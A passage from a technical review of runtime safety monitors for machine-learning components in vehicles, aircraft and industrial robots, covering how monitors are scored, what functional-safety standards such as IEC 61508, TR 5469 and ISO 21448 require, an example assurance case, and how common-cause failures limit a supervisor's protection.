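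### Harm prevented, harm remaining and service lost

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost measure a monitor's effect on the whole system. In the simplest case, every wrong output is equally dangerous, and the three measures are shares of all images:

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all images

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all images

availability cost = correct outputs rejected ÷ all images.

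In the invented example, the perfect detector of unusual images has a safety gain of 0.04, a residual hazard of 0.03 and an availability cost of 0.06. Judged as a detector of errors, it is right on 910 of the 1,000 images (91% accuracy). A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 930 (93%), but its safety gain would be zero.

Counting images can still be misleading, because an error in one image does not always cause an accident, and one false alarm can affect many later images. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* demonstrates this with a simulated car whose learned detector looks for pedestrians. The monitor used fixed rules to check for low contrast and for detection boxes that suddenly appeared in front of the car. The researchers ran 53 simulations of a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, with different image faults such as smoke, sun flare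 and noise.

| Basis of the score | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors in single images, with few false alarms. Over whole driving runs, it prevented only half of the accidents. It also cut driving time by 80%, because every alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of images, the first would come after about 15 images on average, in a run of 220. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so 80% is a pessimistic estimate, but the single-image score doesn't count the interruption at all.

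A wrong rejection can also reduce safety. The same study examined a drone choosing an emergency landing place. The drone's monitor re-examined possible places in more detail and rejected any that seemed to contain a road or a building. It removed about 80% of the hazard when measured over individual places, but only about a third when measured by where the drone finally landed. If the monitor rejects the only safe place, the drone has to stop its motors and come down by parachute wherever it is.

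### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft could then calculate its position from the runway's position in the image. The study combines methods from safety engineering and machine learning by sorting monitors according to the problem they are meant to detect.

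| Monitor | What it looks for | How it works in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain monitor | Conditions for which nobody designed the system | Compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees |
| Unusual-input monitor | Images unlike the training images | Measures brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges, and rejects extreme values |
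| Model-error monitor | Signs that the network has misread this image | Compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections |

The first two monitors examine the situation and the image before the network runs, but the model-error monitor needs the network's result. During training, this monitor collects the network's internal values for each correct detection, sorts them into groups and records the range of each group. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all these ranges. Following a suggestion by Guérin and colleagues, the team left the network's wrong detections out of the training so that the monitor would not learn to accept them.

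Many published methods for finding unusual inputs also use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these methods as model-error monitors, because an alarm could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has made an error on an ordinary one. The distinction seems sensible, since engineers can tell only from the input whether the aircraft has met something new.

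The images came from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite and aerial pictures. The team removed more than a third of the training images because they fell outside the conditions defined for the system. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked its position too imprecisely or reported a runway that was not there.

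| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unusual input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The first three columns of figures are the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost as percentages of all images. The last column is calculated from them.

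Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since the gain from a combination is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the gains from several random monitors would also nearly add up, because their rejections would seldom overlap. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so about 20% of the outputs a random monitor rejected would have been wrong, and the operating-domain and unusual-input monitors barely did better than that.

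Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images. They caught errors in 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all outputs to 17.7% among those the monitors accepted. Only the model-error monitor was clearly better than chance in this test.

The operating-domain monitor is still worth keeping because, outside the defined conditions, a correct output may be luck, and nobody has tested whether the outputs will stay correct. The monitor's rules are also simple enough for engineers to verify, although in this study the monitor could not check the weather because the data did not record it.

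### Fog, blur and noise

The team then altered the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The unusual-input monitor was very effective against some of these changes, mainly because it rejected nearly everything. In the strongest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of the images. The monitor caught almost all of these errors, but it also rejected so many correct outputs that the aircraft could have used only about 5% of the images. With the weakest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68%.

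The monitor was much less effective against a medium blur like that of frosted glass. The network was wrong on 38.6% of these images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of the errors. It rejected a slightly larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones. The blur probably changed the four measured properties too little for the monitor to detect.

Under the strongest noise, the model-error monitor did worse than chance. It rejected 46% of the network's correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. A likely explanation is that the network found no runway in most of the noisy images. The monitor checks the internal values behind each detection, so it cannot check an image in which the network detects nothing. SMIRK's autoencoder has the same limitation when the detector misses a pedestrian.

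Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for altered images because such conditions are rare. Faulty cameras may be rare, but the argument is less convincing for fog, when pilots would most welcome help finding the runway. The researchers conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

The study scored each image separately and did not simulate a landing, so it does not show how many approaches the monitors would interrupt. An aircraft might manage without a few consecutive images if it had another source of position data. If a monitor rejected every image for a minute, the pilot would have to land by other means or abandon the approach.

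### What practitioners monitor

Nobody labels each image with the correct answer while the system is in service, so engineers cannot count errors directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on monitoring across many industries, including 36 from outside academic publishing, such as company blogs and white papers. The publications cover four areas: data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use (including fairness and privacy). They cover model performance and drift much more than responsible use.

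Drift is a change over time in the data or in how the model should interpret it. The inputs have drifted if pedestrians start wearing winter coats that were missing from the training data, and the outputs have drifted if the detector suddenly reports half as many pedestrians as last month. Engineers use both signs as substitutes for the error rate, which they cannot measure. Like unusual images, drift is not a reliable sign of errors, because the detector may recognize people in winter coats and still miss people in ordinary clothes.

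Drift monitoring also has a different purpose from SMIRK's autoencoder. It compares large collections of inputs or outputs, so it is more like predicting brake wear than supervising the brake during a journey. An alarm might lead engineers to collect new images and retrain the detector, but it would come too late to protect a pedestrian in front of the car. Naveed and colleagues also found few monitoring tools that companies could automate and adapt to their own systems.

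A carmaker could check the monitor by labelling a random sample of recent images and recalculating how many errors it catches. As the detector improves, this requires labelling more images. If the detector is wrong on one image in 10,000, the carmaker would have to label about 300,000 images to find 30 errors.

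## What safety standards ask of an AI monitor

A carmaker can label images to measure how many errors its monitor catches, but it still has to decide how many are enough. Engineers usually take such limits from safety standards. Most of these standards were written for software that follows a specification, and they contain little about learned models. The current edition of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, dates from 2010. Its few lines on AI cover AI that supervises other components, not AI that performs a safety function.

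### The lines on AI in IEC 61508

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes the main passage, clause C.3.9 of Part 7. The clause suggests using AI to support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions, on the grounds that the rules of such a system might be "derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them.

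That reasoning applies to an expert system, a kind of AI whose rules people write and can read. A model trained on recordings of faulty scanners has no such rules to check, so the clause's argument for using AI does not apply to it, even though the clause covers the job it would do.

Part 3, on software, rates techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. It does not recommend using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 to 4, and it gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. A monitor that adjusted a dirty scanner's readings to compensate for the dirt would be correcting a fault. The rating arguably does not apply to a monitor that only cuts the robot's power, because this does not correct the fault.

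Braband and Schäbe explain the rating by the risk that an AI reaction to a fault would make the control system unpredictable. In their view, AI that is a planned feature of the control system is different because it is not a reaction to a fault. By that argument, the rating is less likely to apply to a learned pedestrian detector than to a learned monitor, which exists to react to faults. But unpredictability is a smaller concern if the monitor can only trigger one fixed stop.

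### An early map of the clauses

In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara listed five ways to fit a learned component into the existing standards and matched each to specific clauses. They also scored each for cost and difficulty, where a lower score is better.

| Approach | Clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety monitor | IEC 61508-2, 7.4; ISO 26262-4, 6; ISO 13849-1, Category 2 | 7 |
| Three or more different models | ISO 26262-5, Figure B.2 | 11 |
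| Assessed development process | IEC 61508-3, 7.4.2.12 and 7.4.2.13; ISO 26262-2, 6.4.12 | 7 |
| Measured rate of dangerous outputs | IEC TS 62998-1, 5 | 5 |
| Record of long service | IEC 61508-3, 7.4.2.12; ISO 26262-8, 14; ISO 13849-1, Table 7 | 5 |

A separate monitor takes over the integrity requirement from the learned component. If the monitor is also learned, this doesn't help, and the manufacturer needs one of the other approaches for the monitor.

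Measuring the rate of dangerous outputs suits a monitor quite well. If *L* is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and *D* the number of demands per hour, the share of correct outputs *P* must satisfy

*P* > 1 − *L* ÷ *D*.

In the robot cell, the camera must therefore miss fewer than one person in a million, but the monitor on the cheaper scanner is allowed to miss almost one fault in ten, because the monitor has to act only when the scanner fails.

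A record of long service is much less useful for a monitor. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 1 at 3 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 monitors would collect in about four months. But if the scanners they supervise fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, only about three dangerous failures would occur in that time. The record would show that the monitors kept running but give almost no evidence of whether they detect faults. Morikawa and Matsubara add that the software must stay identical throughout, which rules out retraining.

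### AI that diagnoses and AI that decides

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. TR 5469 classifies AI by how a safety-related system uses it. The last column of this table applies the report's definitions to the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
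|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make automated decisions | Camera that stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the system, makes no automated decisions, as in diagnosis | Monitor whose warnings a technician must act on |
| B1 | Development tool for a function in which automated decisions are possible | Tool that generates the stop logic |
| B2 | Development tool without automated decisions | Tool that suggests fault trials |
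| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Extra monitor on a scanner that is already good enough |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Isolated uptime monitor that nobody uses for safety |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for developing and reviewing class I technology. Class II technology requires methods beyond those standards to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and engineers can identify them. For class III, no such methods are known.

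The manufacturer's options depend on both level and class. For class I, the manufacturer can follow existing standards at every level. For class II, it needs an "appropriate set of requirements" at levels A1 to C. For class III, the committee knew of no adequate set at those levels when it published the document. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

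A monitor that stops the robot by itself is hard to assign to a level in TR 5469. The report gives diagnosis as the example for A2, but that level excludes automated decisions, so A1 seems to fit better. The choice may matter less than it appears, because a class II monitor needs an appropriate set of requirements at either level, and TR 5469 has no ready-made list for either. A note to A2 makes a more useful distinction, which is that the assessment can change depending on whether the diagnosis is critical to safety or is one minor contributor among many.

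Different parts of one monitor can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the network is more likely to be class II or III. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by studying a trained model and rewriting what it has learned as conventional software. For example, if the scanner's model relies mainly on weaker echoes from the far wall, they could program a limit for those echoes and verify it like any other rule, although they might lose some of the model's ability to recognise combinations of symptoms.

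At levels A1 to C, the classification allows a system to learn only before it enters service. A brake monitor that keeps relearning what is normal while in service would therefore not qualify for those levels. It could qualify for level D if it were isolated enough, but that isolation would prevent it from protecting anyone.

### The new edition and TS 22440

IEC 61508 is about to adopt these classes. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but it is still in development, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new Part 1 treats AI as a "software technology class" and mostly refers readers to outside guidance.

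A draft of its scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is more specific. Part 1 would apply unchanged to class I, and with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II. For class III, the draft states only that the hardware running the software can have a SIL.

TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, which a technical report cannot, so it could define the "appropriate set" of requirements that TR 5469 leaves open. A manufacturer could then show an assessor which requirements its class II monitor meets, without first having to justify its choice of them.

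The existing wording on AI may stay for now. TR 5469 describes the entry on fault correction as under review, but IEC's list of main changes to Part 7 covers proof from long service and not AI. The changes to Part 2 affect monitors more, because IEC has added requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. Gofore (2025), a software company, hopes that clearer rules on dormant failures will end arguments with assessors about "diagnostics of diagnostics", or how much supervision a supervisor needs.

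### Monitors that work as built and still miss faults

SMIRK's autoencoder rejected a construction worker in thousands of images, although no part had failed and the program ran as written. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not readily cover such an error. ISO 21448 covers it under the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk that remains when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

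Under ISO 21448, the autoencoder's weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the work clothes are a triggering condition that makes the system behave dangerously. The manufacturer has to look for such conditions, estimate the risk, and improve the function or restrict its use. For SMIRK, that could mean adding workers to the training data or keeping the system out of roadworks. The manufacturer must also search for unknown hazardous situations and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

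*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that an earlier version of the standard covered driver assistance and left open whether higher levels of automation needed more. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to AI components in vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs as well as design errors and random hardware faults. The manufacturer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the data suits those requirements, build a safety argument and keep checking that argument after the vehicles are on the road.

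For a monitor, those requirements have to limit two kinds of inadequate output, accepting a wrong result and rejecting a correct one. In SMIRK, rejecting a correct result means not braking for a real person. If the requirements had limited only ghost braking, the autoencoder would have looked like a clear success.

### The AI Act's missing standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. None of these documents gives a manufacturer that presumption. According to the European Parliament's research service, the only harmonised standard published under the Act by October 2026 covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

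A manufacturer has to make its own case that 90% coverage is good enough for a scanner monitor, and that it has run enough fault trials to demonstrate that coverage. A quality-management standard can require the manufacturer to keep records and control changes, but it can't determine what coverage is sufficient or how many trials are needed.

### A safety case for the scanner's monitor

Adler and Klaes recommend making the argument in an assurance case, a structured document that links a claim to evidence and states the assumptions behind it. They think the usual tables of measures for each SIL would work badly for learned models. The tables do not state how effective each software measure has to be, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for AI is equivalent to an old one for programmed software.

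The short case below is for the cheaper scanner in the robot cell. The scanner's rating is insufficient, and the designer relies on the monitor to make up for it.

| Part of the case | What the manufacturer states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor detects at least 90% of the scanner's dangerous failure rate and stops the arm within 36 seconds | All the rows below |
| Assumptions | The scanner fails dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times an hour, people enter about once an hour, and the walls stay where they are | Failure analysis, entry counts, site inspection |
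| Data | The training data covers every listed type of fault, and no scanner appears in both the training and the test data | Records of scanner, place and date |
| Fault trials | The monitor detected all 56 faults, chosen in proportion to their expected rates | Trial log |
| Timing | 30 seconds of scans, 1 second of computing, 1 second to cut the power and stop | Slowest measured times and a guaranteed limit for the computer |
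| Independence | The monitor has its own computer, power supply and relay | Circuit diagrams, analysis of shared causes |
| Loss of the monitor | The robot stops if the monitor's signal is missing for a second | Tests with a frozen and a disconnected monitor |
| Updates | The monitor does not learn in service, and each new version needs new trials | Version records, change procedure |

The plan calls for 56 trials because the list of faults is probably incomplete. With a complete list, 29 trials without a miss would support a claim of 90% coverage at 95% confidence. If unlisted faults make up 5% of the dangerous failure rate and the monitor detects none of them, it has to detect 94.7% of the listed faults to reach 90% overall. Showing that at the same confidence takes 56 trials without a miss. If undetected, unlisted faults made up more than 10% of the rate, no number of trials on listed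 faults could support the claim.

The timing holds only if the monitor uses a rolling window, always assessing the most recent 30 seconds. If it assessed separate 30-second blocks, a fault that began just after the start of one block might go unrecognised until the end of the next, nearly a minute later.

Even on separate hardware, the monitor is not fully independent, because it still gets its data from the scanner. If the scanner froze and kept sending its last healthy scan, the walls would still appear in the right place. A simple counter in each scan would reveal the freeze without machine learning. If the monitor shared a computer with other software, the manufacturer would also have to show that the other programs could not delay the monitor or overwrite its memory. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on techniques for this.

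If the scanner were fully rated and the monitor only an extra, the robot would not have to stop if the monitor failed. A warning and a repair deadline would be enough.

Updates include changes that involve no retraining. If an engineer raises the alarm threshold because operators complain about false alarms, the model stays the same, but its coverage may fall below 90%. TR 5469 recommends listing, during development, the events that could trigger a change and the checks that must follow. These events include anomalies found in service.

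Whoever builds and runs the cell also has to know the assumptions. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if their clothing lets enough of it through. The scanner's monitor similarly depends on the walls. If factory staff move a row of shelves, they may have to record a new outline and repeat some of the trials, and they will know this only if the supplier has written the assumption down.

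The published lift-brake study would partly fill the rows on data and fault trials and leave the others empty. Its monitor is not connected to the lift's controller, so nobody can yet measure the monitor's reaction time or test what happens when it fails.

### Revising the estimate in service

Once the monitors are running, real failures can show whether the workshop trials were representative. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for updating such estimates. They run a learned component in shadow mode, where its outputs do not affect the machine, and count its successes and failures. They keep a separate count for each situation, because a component with a low overall failure rate can still work badly in some conditions.

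With *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated probability of a correct output is

(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2).

The added numbers represent a neutral starting assumption of 50%, which matters less as more data is collected. The method also calculates the remaining uncertainty as 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2).

Herd and colleagues applied this to a neural network that looks for people in road images.

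| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated probability of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure corresponds to a failure probability of about 35%. In fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated failure probability is 75%, but this is based on only 22 people. Changing the starting assumption from 10% to 90% raises the detection estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3% and barely changes the estimate for clear days.

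If the system is unsure which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations. A failure in conditions that are 80% likely to be rain and 20% likely to be dry adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. In a simulation that assumed the system always knew which of eight situations it was in, the estimates approached the known failure rates over 5,000 cycles. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to foggy dawns, the foggy-dawn estimate rose noticeably because there was so little genuine foggy-dawn data to outweigh the misassigned results.

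The same approach would help with the scanner's monitor. At 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 scanners would have about nine such failures a year. If the monitors detect seven of the nine, combining these results with the 56 successful workshop trials gives an estimated coverage of 95.5%, which appears to support the claim of 90%. The field failures alone give an estimate of 72.7%, and the true coverage could be as low as about 45%, at 95% confidence. The manufacturer should then investigate the two misses and withdraw the claim until it can explain them.

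The monitor's coverage can be measured only if somebody finds the failures it missed. A pedestrian detector's errors show up when people label the images, but a scanner failure the monitor misses stays hidden until an inspection or an accident. If technicians inspected only the scanners that raised an alarm, the recorded coverage would be close to 100% however many failures the monitor missed. They therefore also need to regularly inspect scanners that appear healthy. False alarms are much easier to count, because every hour with a working scanner provides data on them.

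Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives old and new evidence equal weight, so it can hide a gradual decline. It also treats all misses in a situation as equally serious and has no estimate for situations that nobody has defined, which for the monitor would include a new kind of scanner fault.

### Credit or extra protection

Experts disagree about whether a learned monitor may count towards the required integrity level. If it does, the designer can use a cheaper scanner. Otherwise, the scanner must meet the level alone, and the monitor can only add protection beyond what the manufacturer claims.

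Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, believe that an AI system can meet a SIL under strict conditions. The assessor must be able to examine the model, the training data must represent real use, and either the model must make no errors on that data or the manufacturer must be able to calculate its error probability well. They would treat the system's errors statistically and reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for those errors.

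Railway standard-setters are more cautious. iTeh's *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the software standard EN 50716 that would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical. Beckers similarly advises using AI in assistance functions for now. Ladkin (2024), commenting on TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. TR 5469 is compatible with both positions, since a monitor can be part of the safety-related system at levels A1 and A2 or an addition to it at level C.

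According to Adler and Klaes, learned classifiers typically get between one in 10 and one in 1,000 cases wrong, while a function at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, may fail in at most one demand in 10,000. That error rate is too high for a classifier to perform a SIL 4 function itself. But a monitor with 90% coverage may miss one fault in 10, which is within the range that ordinary classifiers already reach. The obstacle to crediting a learned monitor with that coverage is doubt about whether the faults used to test it resemble real ones.

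Limited credit therefore seems defensible for faults that the manufacturer has listed, tested and continues to check in service, but not for a general ability to notice that something is wrong. Misleading evidence about a monitor also does more harm when the design takes credit for the monitor than when the monitor is an extra. If the cheaper scanner's monitor has a true coverage of 50% instead of 90%, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the claimed figure. If the same monitor is an extra on SICK's scanner, the rate is at most the 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour that the designer had already accepted, even if the monitor detects nothing.

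## How much protection a supervisor adds when both can fail together

A supervisor gives little protection if it tends to fail at the same time as the performer. In a workshop, for example, dust could make a laser scanner miss people and also cover the lens of the camera that checks the scanner. Fault trials on clean equipment would not reveal this common-cause failure.

### The miss rate that matters

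The share of demands that go unprotected is the performer's failure rate times the supervisor's miss rate on those failures. If the performer fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the supervisor misses 10% of these failures, 1 demand in 10,000 goes unprotected.

Now suppose a fifth of the performer's failures have a cause that always blinds the supervisor, which still misses 10% of the others. The miss rate becomes

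0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%,

and 2.8 demands in 10,000 go unprotected. Improving the supervisor's ordinary performance would not help much. Even if it caught every failure outside the shared cause, 2 demands in 10,000 would remain unprotected. If the designer instead added a separate sensor, so that the shared cause blinded the supervisor only half the time, the figure would fall to 1.9.

Engineers can easily get the miss rate wrong if they test the supervisor on its own. Suppose 90% of demands come by day and 10% at night, and the supervisor misses 5% of failures by day and 50% at night. Weighting these rates by the number of demands gives a miss rate of 9.5%. But if 80% of the performer's failures happen at night, the supervisor misses 41% of failures overall.

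Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that this mistake can make the estimate too high or too low. They also point out that a supervisor's coverage depends on which performer it supervises. In principle, the same supervisor could catch every failure of one performer and none of another's.

### Situations that are hard for both

Performer and supervisor can fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the standard formula for two channels, A and B, that each try to handle the same demand:

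P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B).

Here *p*A and *p*B are the channels' average failure probabilities, and *θ* is how difficult a particular demand is for each channel. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both.

For example, suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and 0.01% of the easy ones, and the channels fail independently within each group. Each channel then fails on about 1.1 demands in 1,000. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of about 1 in 800,000 demands, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

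Recent measurements of camera and lidar detectors show this effect. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a learned detector of each type on the same road scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The miss rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses, all objects | Lidar misses, objects the camera missed |
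|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 46.4% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 58.2% |

Both detectors do worse on distant objects, which explains part of the overall dependence between their misses. But within every distance band, the lidar detector also did worse on objects the camera missed, probably because some were small or partly hidden. The miss rates are high partly because a detection counted only if its position was accurate enough. Even so, a designer who used the lidar detector to supervise the camera and assumed their misses were independent would expect it to miss about 16% of the objects within 10 metres that the camera missed, but it missed 28%.

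### A supervisor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this problem for very simple channels. Their idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

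Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. They replace the simple channel's failure rate with *q*, the probability that it is not perfect. The chance that both channels fail on a demand is then at most

*p*A × *q*.

Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. The proof pessimistically assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Imperfection is a property of the whole design, so knowing that the simple channel is imperfect doesn't help predict whether the complex one will fail on a given demand. The probability that the complex channel fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because a perfect channel handles those as well.

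This reasoning treats *p*A and *q* as known, but assessors can only estimate them, and one doubt can affect both estimates. For instance, both channels might rest on the same misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that such a shared problem defeats both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *q*.

With the example values of 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*A and 10⁻² for *q*, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced *p*A and *q* to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵ because *C* alone is 10⁻⁵.

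Assessors can support a claim that *q* is small with a formal proof, a thorough review and tests without failures, but a single test failure invalidates the claim. The result therefore favours a supervisor simple enough to be proved correct. One example is the geometric obstacle check in Perception Simplex, although its proof covers only certain obstacles and conditions.

A learned monitor that catches 90% of failures is certainly imperfect, so *q*, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1 and adding the monitor does not lower the bound. To show how much the monitor helps, the designer has to measure how often it misses the performer's failures instead. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes, but a monitor that misses one failure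 in ten fails far too often to qualify.

### False alarms and the wrong property

Littlewood and Rushby also adapt the bound to a monitor that only watches another channel and raises an alarm. Two rates matter:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F* × *q*₁

rate of false alarms ≤ *M*₂ + *G* × *q*₂.

*F* is the performer's failure rate, and *G* is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms. *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect in each respect. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover failures of anything the two channels share, such as a sensor. The total risk is the sum of each error's rate multiplied by the loss from that error.

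A moderately small *q*₁ is enough to limit missed failures. If it is 10⁻³, the monitor removes 99.9% of the performer's failures, apart from those in *M*₁. False alarms are harder to keep rare enough, because the monitor can cause them without another channel failing. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *q*₂ may have to be around 10⁻⁶, or around 10⁻³ if testing has also shown that *G* is low.

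Littlewood and Rushby illustrate both errors with incidents on Airbus aircraft. In February 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. They think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms, but it made the monitor's warning depend on the computers the monitor was supposed to check.

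In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays temporarily went blank. A monitor that treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data had reset the system that carried the data. The data was correct, because the aircraft was rolling that fast.

Proving the monitor's software correct would not have prevented the second incident, because the software did what its designers intended. They had chosen a poor sign of failure for it to monitor. An unusual image is a similarly poor sign that a learned detector is wrong.

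### When training improves the performer

Developers often retrain a learned performer, and each retraining can change the supervisor's miss rate. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network learned to drive by trial and error. The supervisor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with lidar, which the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed.

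The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The car first drove each scenario with the monitor off until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the network's recorded actions, let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash, and counted how many crashes it prevented.

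From the second version to the fifth, the network became much safer on its own, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor missed | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
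| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In normal traffic, the monitor would have prevented 0.38 of the 0.50 crashes per kilometre with the second version of the network, but only about 0.17 of the 0.29 with the fifth. Training had removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but none of the others. The network had learned to avoid the easy hazards, which were also easy for the monitor.

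Retraining therefore makes the whole vehicle safer only if the performer's failure rate falls by a larger factor than the supervisor's miss rate rises. With twice as many vehicles, the network's crash rate fell by 26%, but the miss rate rose by 60%. An engineer who applied the monitor's measured coverage on the second version to the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174.

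These figures do not predict what would happen in a real car. The network still crashed every two or three kilometres, and the researchers trained it only once. In normal traffic, the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could be chance. The monitor also could not cause accidents in this experiment, because it was allowed to brake only when a crash was already coming. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common.

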